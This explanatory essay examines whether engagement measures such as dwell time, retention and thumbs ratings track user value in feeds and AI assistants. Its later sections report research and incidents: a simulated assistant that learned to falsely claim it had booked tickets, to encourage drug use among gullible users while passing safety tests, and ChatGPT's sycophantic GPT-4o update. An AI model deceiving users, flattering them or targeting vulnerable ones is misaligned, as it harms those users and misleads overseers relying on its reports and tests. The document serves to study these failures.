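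Hsiao and colleagues consider an earlier study that measured both a surrogate and the outcome, and a new study that measured only the surrogate. They generate many relationships between surrogate and outcome that differ slightly from the one in the earlier study, and count how often the new treatment would turn out to be harmful. If small differences are enough to make it harmful, the surrogate is a poor basis for a decision. A company that surveyed users about its old feed but has only dwell times for the new one is in the same position. However, it can survey users of the new feed this week, while a drug trial may have to wait years to measure deaths.

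### When users' preferences change

So far, each person's satisfaction with an article has stayed the same while the feed changed. But people can come to like what they see often. If the satisfaction Sᵢ itself changes with β while the times stay the same, the identity gains a term:

dE[S]/dβ = Cov(T, S) + E[dSᵢ/dβ].

In the example at β = 1, the covariance is −0.27. Suppose that beyond this point people get used to padded articles and rate them 1.5 higher for each unit of β. Padded articles have 24% of the showings, so this adds 0.36 to the rate of change, and mean satisfaction rises at a rate of 0.09 instead of falling. A survey would show an improvement even as the feed filled with articles that the same people used to rate at zero.

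Whether that is a real improvement depends on whether users' earlier or later preferences count. People acquire some tastes they are glad of, so a rule against all change would be too strict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes comparing the preferences a policy would produce with two reference points: the ones users started with, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. The method predicts the shift before a company deploys the policy, and a penalty can then discourage shifts that stray too far from both. In simulations, policies trained with the penalty kept preferences much closer to the reference points. The simulated users' preferences changed according to a model inspired by econometrics, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee the same results with real people.

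A penalty on each separate recommendation might not be enough. In the diabetes simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that kept each insulin dose close to the starting policy's, but slightly low doses added up and left patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A feed could likewise differ little from the old one at any moment and still change what people want over several months. To detect that, a company would have to track users' preferences over those months and compare them with those of a group that kept the old feed.

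## What experiments on engagement-ranked feeds have found

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a fault gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because the first results had not helped, and they clicked more ads because the ads were more relevant by comparison. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the fault appeared to improve Bing's performance on those measures.

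To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The random split fixes the number of users, so that number can't be used to judge an experiment's success. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back, and queries per session should fall, provided that people still finish what they came to do. Total queries can grow even when both measures get worse. For example, if queries per session rise by 15% and sessions per user fall by 4%, total queries rise by 10%. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments.

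The engineers called the results very poor, and the fault was so obvious that there is little reason to doubt them. The experiment concerned queries, not dwell time. But someone who has to search three times for one answer also spends longer searching, and Kohavi and colleagues warn that long sessions may be a sign of frustration.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's ranking while it was working as intended. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while collecting them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then answered questions about all of these tweets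 in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter.

As of April 2023, Twitter's formula combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and watching an embedded video. Only one of the ten, lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, appears to have used dwell time, so this experiment did not test dwell time alone.

The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations of the answers about chronological tweets.

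| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones overall, but they liked the ranked tweets less when the subject was politics, where the ranking favoured angry tweets.

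The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to judge every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed, since people write what the ranking rewards and follow accounts it has shown them.

The ranking had a much larger effect on how much people used Twitter. From 2016, Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for comparison, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. That figure appears in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which combines public evidence with the views of 18 workshop participants, many of them from seven large platforms. If people value each ranked tweet about as much as a chronological one, they may get more out of Twitter in total by seeing more tweets. Whether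 they are better off depends on what they would otherwise have done with the time.

### A model of staying longer for less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model that includes this drawback. They compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the crisps or may be hoping that the host won't refill it, so heavy use of a feed doesn't by itself show that a user wants more.

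The model treats a person as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other thinks ahead, and the researchers take its preferences to be the person's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item while the person is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else they could have done in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that they are still interested.
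- p is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to view another, which the researchers call "moreishness".

Interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these is worth v − W. After that, only impulse keeps the person there. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p). Each extra item gives the person nothing and costs them W. Altogether,

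expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, the person doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that W = 1 and q = 0.9. The table shows what happens as a platform selects more moreish items. In the third column the items are no more enjoyable than before, while in the fourth they become more enjoyable, with v rising by 0.4 for each unit of p.

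| p | Items per session | Net value if v = 1.5 | Net value if v = 1.5 + 0.4p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, sessions get longer until the person abruptly quits. In the third column, every gain in session length makes the person worse off, while in the fourth, the first gains help and later ones hurt. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both cases the person gets no net value when the average session is at its longest.

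A platform can't detect the difference from session length. A 13-item session in the third column is worth 2, but it would have been worth 6.5 if p had stayed at zero and better items had held the person's interest for 13 items instead of 10. The right response to longer sessions therefore depends on why they are longer, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a platform find out.

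In the model, a person's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, and opens it whenever the net value is above zero. Someone whose sessions have fallen in value from 5 to 1 comes back just as reliably as before. Within the model, return visits therefore show that an app is worth something to its users, but not how much.

### How much use do people want to cut?

The model allows for unwanted use but does not estimate how much there is. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated this with a 2020 experiment on roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, covering six platforms. One of its two interventions let people limit their own future screen time. This substantially reduced their use, which suggests that some of it was unwanted, because people already using the platforms as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits. The researchers then fitted an economic model to the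 results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, meaning time people would not have spent if they had kept to their own plans.

The 31% estimate is less certain than the behaviour observed in the experiment because it depends on the economic model. The experiment changed what people could do about their use but didn't change how the feeds ranked posts, so it can't show how much of the unwanted time came from ranking and how much from notifications, boredom or having a phone within reach.

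Allcott and colleagues also found signs that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that people can judge in advance what a session will be worth. If people often misjudge it, some will keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off, and retention will be a weaker sign of value than it is in the model.

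Courts have begun to consider the same issue. According to Brookings (2026), the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The ruling concerns the companies' design choices and does not measure how far the time users spend departs from their own judgement.

### Evidence that time and return visits track value

By the same estimate, self-control problems do not account for 69% of social media use. Defenders of engagement ranking can also point out that people are free to leave, and that they use feeds less when companies remove the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues collected several such experiments:

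| Experiment with a chronological or partly chronological feed | Change in use |
|---|---|
| Facebook, after 10 days (2018 document) | Time −3%, and still falling |
| Facebook, average over three months (2020) | Time −20% |
| Instagram, average over three months (2020) | Time −10% |
| Twitter, long-term comparison group | Tweets seen per day −38% |

Several platforms also told the workshop that people with chronological feeds came back less often, and that the effect lasted for months or years. Impulse is a less plausible explanation for this than for longer sessions, because people have to choose to open an app. But the experiments did not test engagement ranking by itself, because the companies' normal feeds also used measures of quality. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Losing the quality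 filtering may have reduced return visits as much as losing the engagement predictions did.

The most direct evidence in favour of time as a measure comes from YouTube, which in 2012 switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. This suggests that watch time was a better guide than clicks to what people would come back for. It doesn't show that more watch time is always better, because the comparison was only with clicks, a worse proxy.

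Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, analysed more than two million survey answers from users of a commercial recommender. They compared each rating, from 1 to 5, with the completion ratio (the time a person spent on an item divided by its length). Higher ratings went with higher median completion ratios, but people who had completed the same proportion of an item often gave very different ratings, much as Jiang and colleagues found for web pages.

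The relationship also seems to weaken among the posts that draw the most engagement. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the site's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like the posts. An internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that people were less likely to call the most widely seen posts "good for the world" than the average post. However, someone may enjoy a post that they think does harm.

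Few people switch off a ranked feed when they can. Researchers estimated the share at between 1 and 10% on Twitter. But leaving the feed on is weak evidence of preferring it, because most people never change their settings. Meta found that 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on, whereas 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

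### Large changes with small effects on satisfaction

In 2018, Facebook changed its feed's ranking objective to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Compared with a group kept on the earlier ranking, the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Other Facebook surveys about the feed, also with large samples, found effects that were barely significant or not significant.

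These results could mean that the objective matters little to users, or that the surveys were too blunt to detect its effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about

16 / d²

answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. For d = 0.05 that is 6,400 answers, and for d = 0.01 it is 160,000. If only 2% of people respond, the company has to show the second survey to 8 million people in each group. Time spent needs no such survey, which helps to explain why companies keep using it.

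### Training on survey answers

A company can use survey answers to train its recommender as well as to check the result. Arab News reported that YouTube had begun using a large, continuing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently, and promoting those videos. The aim was to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. Most people never answer the survey, so the company has to predict what they would have said.

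*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube model that predicts engagement behaviours, including clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction behaviours, including likes, dismissals and ratings. The system multiplies the predictions together into one score, using weights that engineers set by hand.

Predicting many things with one network can make each prediction worse, so the researchers tried a design in which several smaller networks, called experts, specialise. Each prediction then draws on a different mixture of experts. They compared three versions with YouTube users against a smaller standard network:

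| Model | Multiplications per prediction | Time spent watching recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger standard network | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Better predictions raised both watching time and survey ratings, so one could improve without the other getting worse. But the test compared network designs rather than comparing a system that used satisfaction with one that ignored it, so the percentages don't measure how much the survey answers contributed.

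Christakopoulou and colleagues ran something closer to that comparison. Their recommender learns by reinforcement, like Kuaishou's, and the control version received a reward for engagement only. In the new version, a second part of the network estimated the probability, s, that the person would give the item 4 or 5 out of 5. The reward then became

engagement × s if s is above 0.75, and zero otherwise.

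If engagement were measured in seconds, 200 seconds on an item with s = 0.9 would score 180, while 300 seconds on an item with s = 0.7 would score 0 because of the cut-off. Without the cut-off, the second item would score 210, more than the first. In live tests, multiplying engagement by s without a cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

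With the cut-off, the test on randomly assigned users ran for over a month:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Survey answers of 5 | +0.48% |
| Survey answers of 1 or 2 | −1.89% |
| Satisfying engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

These effects are small, partly because the new reward applied to only one of several programs that propose items before a final ranking. Survey answers were too scarce to serve as the main measure, so the researchers used another model's predictions to divide engagement into satisfying and unsatisfying. Both the reward and the main test of its success therefore relied on predictions. The result is more convincing because the real survey answers moved in the same direction, as did likes and dislikes, which the satisfaction model had not used.

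*Learned Ranking Function* (2024), by Wu, Chang and colleagues, describes a system that YouTube has deployed with the stated aim of maximising long-term satisfaction. The system still relies on predictions of short-term behaviour.

### How surveys mislead

People who answer surveys are more satisfied than people who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues) reports a response rate of about 2% overall, which rose with the rating. If a company surveys 1,000 satisfied people, of whom 3% answer, and 1,000 dissatisfied people, of whom 1% answer, it receives 30 satisfied answers and 10 dissatisfied ones. It then concludes that 75% are satisfied when the true figure is 50%.

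The researchers corrected for this with the same inverse weighting that search engines use for position. They trained a model to estimate each person's chance of responding to a survey about each item, then gave more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall, with the largest drop among people who rarely answered surveys, but it rose slightly among those who answered most often.

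The correction works only to the extent that the model accurately predicts how likely each person is to respond. If the satisfied and dissatisfied people in the example look identical in the company's data, the model predicts a 2% chance of answering for everyone. All 40 answers then get the same weight, and the estimate stays at 75%. The researchers also capped the weights, which leaves some of the bias in place.

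The wording of survey questions also matters. Participants in the workshop found that people give almost everything 4 or 5 out of 5, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones. One YouTube survey therefore offered four favourable answers, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one unfavourable answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can manipulate surveys by trying different wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question it can use to justify demoting content it already wanted to demote.

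Even when people answer a survey honestly, it is hard to predict how those who did not respond would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. A recommender that selects the items with the highest predicted satisfaction will therefore choose many whose predictions are too high.

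Giving people what they ask for may also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of about twenty they had rated. It had less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about the same. The simulated feed also showed fewer tweets from political opponents. Because it drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, the simulation can't show what a whole platform ranked this way would look like.

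### Quality scores and long comparisons

An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. Paid raters may assign it, or a program may estimate it from signs such as copied text or a misleading headline. Companies often find that demoting low-quality items reduces use at first.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Facebook ran the opposite experiment. For a random group of users, it removed some quality terms from the ranking, including those for clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

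Companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both of these cases, a test of that length would probably have favoured the lower-quality feed. To catch such reversals, a company can keep a long-term holdout, a random group of users who don't get a change for months or years while everyone else does.

However, people in a holdout see posts by writers who have adapted to the ranking everyone else gets, so the comparison misses how the new ranking changes the supply of posts. Some people also give up the app during a two-year test. If analysts compare only those who remain, a ranking can look better because it drove away its unhappiest users. A holdout that records only activity measures whether people use the app more, which habit can also affect.

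Quality scores depend on raters' ideas of quality, which viewers may not share. Platforms can rely less on raters by using viewers' complaints. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the small cross that hides a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Survey answers that a post was worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell by 8 to 10%. But people also report and block posts to suppress opponents, so some platforms limit how much any one person's complaints count, or give less weight to people whose past reports were unreliable.

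### Checking the proxy on random items

All of these systems learn mostly from items selected by an earlier ranking. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction*, describe this bias in YouTube's logs and how to adjust for it by reweighting. The selection can also create relationships in the data that don't exist across all items.

Take a catalogue of 100 items in which quality and dwell time are unrelated:

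| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Long dwell time | 25 | 25 |
| Short dwell time | 25 | 25 |

If the feed shows only items that have high quality or a long dwell time, it hides the 25 items that have neither. All the displayed items with short dwell times are then high quality, compared with half of those with long dwell times. The correlation between dwell time and quality is therefore −0.5 in the feed's log, although it is zero in the catalogue. A different selection rule could hide a real conflict between the two.

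To avoid this, a company can reserve a small share of places for items chosen at random and ask people about them. The survey and the log then cover items that the ranking would have left out. But people also see more items they don't want, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of position without random experiments. Their method raised engagement by 0.24%, but they report no survey result, so the test can't show whether the rankings came closer to what people valued.

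Random selection doesn't remove the bias in who answers the survey, and the result depends on which items the company samples from. Few people would be interested in most of a large catalogue, so sampling from all of it mainly tests whether dwell time can separate those items from the rest. Sampling at random from the few hundred candidates that reach the final ranking is a harder test, because the system has to choose between items that all look promising. Training changes which candidates reach that stage, so the company has to repeat the test after each substantial change to the ranking.

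## What engagement means for AI assistants

A feed chooses among posts that people have already made. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes each reply for one person, so training can change the content itself as well as the choice of what to show. Several measures can take the place of dwell time in a conversation:

- Reading time runs from when a reply appears until the person types again or leaves.
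- The number of turns counts exchanges, each made up of a message from the person and a reply.
- Session length runs from the first message to the last.
- Return is whether the person comes back the next day, or in later weeks.

Turns are better evidence of attention than an open page is, because a new message shows that somebody is there. It is harder to tell whether a longer conversation went well. Suppose two people each ask an assistant why a spreadsheet formula gives an error:

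| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1, of 60 words | 4, of 200 words each |
| Reading time at 238 words a minute | 15 s | 202 s |
| Result | The formula works | The error remains |
| Next day | The person has no reason to return | The person returns to ask again |

A quick exit from an article is often a rejection, but a successful request to an assistant normally ends with the person leaving after one reply. Long conversations aren't necessarily a bad sign either, since someone practising Spanish may want forty turns and benefit from every one. The log also contains the person's own words, such as "that worked, thanks" or "still broken", which a count of turns treats alike despite their different meanings.

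Agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks on their own, make time even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the examples of booking a doctor's appointment and summarising an inbox while the user is elsewhere. If an agent works for 40 minutes and the user then checks the result for three, a log may show a 43-minute session, although the user spent only three minutes on it. A better agent would reduce those three minutes. But checking time also falls when users stop checking, so even a drop in the user's own time is an improvement only if the agent's work is correct.

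### Judges, thumbs and continued use

Companies use three kinds of evidence to improve assistants: ratings by hired judges, reactions from users, and engagement itself.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on judges' ratings. Judges compare candidate replies and say which they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. OpenAI used this method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

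Users can also react to replies, usually with a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company used these reactions as a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has used engagement as a training signal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict whether a person would keep talking and used it to choose the chatbots' replies. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that by April 2025, whether users came back daily or weekly had become an important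 measure for choosing between finished versions of ChatGPT. Neither they nor OpenAI describe using this measure as a reward in training.

Choosing between versions of an assistant is a weaker form of optimisation than training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, says that a test gives one bit of information per proposed update, because the company learns only whether to release it. Picking the best of 16 versions would give four bits, while training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can use a separate label for each of millions of replies. The post argues that such tests have probably had little influence on assistants so far, but that this may be changing, and cites OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, a company that makes testing software. It also reports that OpenAI tracks retention hourly to find faults in Codex, its programming agent. A sudden drop after an update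 probably does mean that something broke, and treating the drop as a warning doesn't require assuming that more use is always better.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They collected 50 million partial conversations from Chai and labelled each reply by what the person did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the person sent at least K more messages, so with K = 2, the last two replies in every conversation counted as unengaging.

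This rule has an obvious flaw. If someone gets good advice, writes "thanks, good night" and goes to bed, the rule labels two replies as bad. The researchers also tried labelling a reply as bad if the person regenerated it, and tried combining the two rules.

The team trained a reward model to predict these labels. For each message a person wrote, the chatbot generated four candidate replies and showed the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model that the team had trained further on novels because standard dialogue datasets had made it bland.

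The team then assigned new users to one of three reward models or to a chatbot without one, and followed them for thirty days. These are the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model:

| The reward model predicted that the person would | Messages per conversation | Replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
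| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention of the three, raising it by 12.1%. Avoiding replies that users would regenerate barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by 24.7%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap could be partly chance, but it is large enough to make conversation length a doubtful guide even to the company's own goal. All the figures are relative, so a 30% gain could mean that 13% of users stayed instead of 10%, or 1.3% instead of 1%.

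More optimisation produced longer conversations. Generating 16 candidates instead of four added 13.62%, and each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain. Conversation length also depended on how quickly the chatbot replied, regardless of what it wrote. Delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3.01%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6.10%.

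Chai asked for a star rating on 5% of replies. The researchers trained reward models to predict these ratings and measured the effect on conversation length, rather than using them to check whether people liked the replies that kept them talking. A model trained to predict whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.81%, while one trained to predict the full four stars lengthened them by only 1.24%. Because 84.3% of ratings were four stars, the scale had little room to distinguish good replies from excellent ones.

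The study did not measure users' welfare. People open Chai to be entertained, so a longer conversation is more likely to be what they wanted than it would be for someone trying to fix a spreadsheet. But the results look the same whether people stayed because the conversation was fun or because they had nobody else to talk to. The paper's text also has the placeholder "X%" where a few results should be, though none of those results are in the table above.

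### Learning which users to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a company trains an AI assistant on users' reactions. One language model played the assistant, and others, instead of real people, played the users rating it.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it held thousands of conversations with the simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it towards the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

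In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the assistant was telling users it had booked the ticket, or trying to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users discussed a temptation such as drug use and rated encouragement highly, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

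Many real people would object to a counsellor who recommended drugs, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible, with backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the highest possible ratings because each group gets the reply it rewards. A model has less opportunity to do this with hired judges, since it usually has no information about who will rate a particular reply.

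A company watching average approval would probably see an improvement. If harmful encouragement raises approval among the 2% of users who are susceptible from 40% to 90%, and nothing else changes, approval among all users rises by one point. Standard tests may not reveal the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant scored no worse than before on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

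The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, making up as much as three quarters of it. This barely reduced the harm but improved the scores on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

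These experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does with real people. The researchers set up the simulated users to give bad ratings for honesty, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The result also appeared when the assistant wasn't told outright that a user was gullible, and with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried to train over ten, the method became unstable and the harm did not increase much, so the experiments provide little evidence about strategies that develop over weeks.

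### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the company knew something had gone wrong. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

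OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed*, published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One of the changes was an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

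The thumbs data is a plausible cause. The covariance identity implies that training on thumbs makes a model more agreeable for as long as agreeable replies get more thumbs up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which is a simpler explanation than the one OpenAI published. OpenAI is more cautious in its own account, where it calls its explanation an early assessment.

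The update had also passed its tests. OpenAI compares new versions by giving them to a small number of users and recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users liked the update. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

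Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried this version, known internally as HH, preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had read the replies, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

Users began complaining within a day or two of the update's full release. They may have differed from the people in the test, or flattery that pleases in one reply may annoy people after fifty. The test's average could also have hidden harm to a few people, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs, but a test on 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, so almost any effect on them would disappear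 in the average.

The restored version also had the problem. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and this was one of them. The company kept this version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI, 0.1% of users still chose the model every day, perhaps 100,000 people. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. These users would score highly on any measure of retention. Their loyalty shows that they valued the model, but not whether it was good for them.

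### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how sycophancy affects people, in which 3,075 American adults discussed personal problems with versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version had instructions to agree with and support the person. For the neutral version, a second step removed validating language from the replies. Two of the studies also included a version that challenged people's views.

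The first study, with 228 people, found that people wanted emotional support and validation much more from friends and family than from AI. The other four studies measured what happened when people used the assistants:

| People | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 391 | Had one conversation, then rated the assistant | The sycophantic version scored higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (0.73), but not significantly for information (0.07) |
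| 592 | Had one conversation, then imagined discussing the problem with someone close | After the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt more that they had talked enough (0.26) |
| 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks, or none | Sycophantic group less satisfied with their social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
| 500 | Tried all three versions briefly | 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one |

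In the three-week study, people in the sycophantic group rated their conversations as more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood. A company that asked for a rating after each session would have concluded that the sycophantic version was better. The same people became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but enjoyed it slightly less.

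The difference in social satisfaction is small, at 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. Two of the main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility, did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be weaker in everyday use. Nobody knows whether the effects would grow or fade over a year.

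The study cannot show whether sycophancy makes people talk for longer or return more often, because the researchers set each session at between 7 and 20 turns and paid people a bonus for completing all 12 sessions. The best evidence is people's choice of which of the three versions they would most want to continue talking to. Those who picked the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

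OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also studied the emotional use of ChatGPT, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This could be because lonely people use ChatGPT more or because heavy use makes people lonelier. Either way, a company would be wrong to treat its heaviest users as its most satisfied ones.

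### Reasons for coming back

Interviews suggest that some people also keep using chatbots because they feel they have few alternatives. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with work or study and moved on to personal matters without noticing. They described real benefits, such as being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged. Many worried about dependence or one-sided validation but continued because therapy was too expensive (one could not afford $200 for a session) or because they didn't want to burden their friends.

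In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, these people have a low W, the value of whatever else they could do with the time. They might return every day to an assistant that helps only a little, because the alternative is no help. Their daily use would then reflect a shortage of therapists as well as the assistant's quality. A sample of eighteen people chosen for this kind of use can't show how common the situation is. Interviews with users also can't establish the claim in the paper's title, that companies optimise these systems for engagement, because users don't see how a company trains its models.

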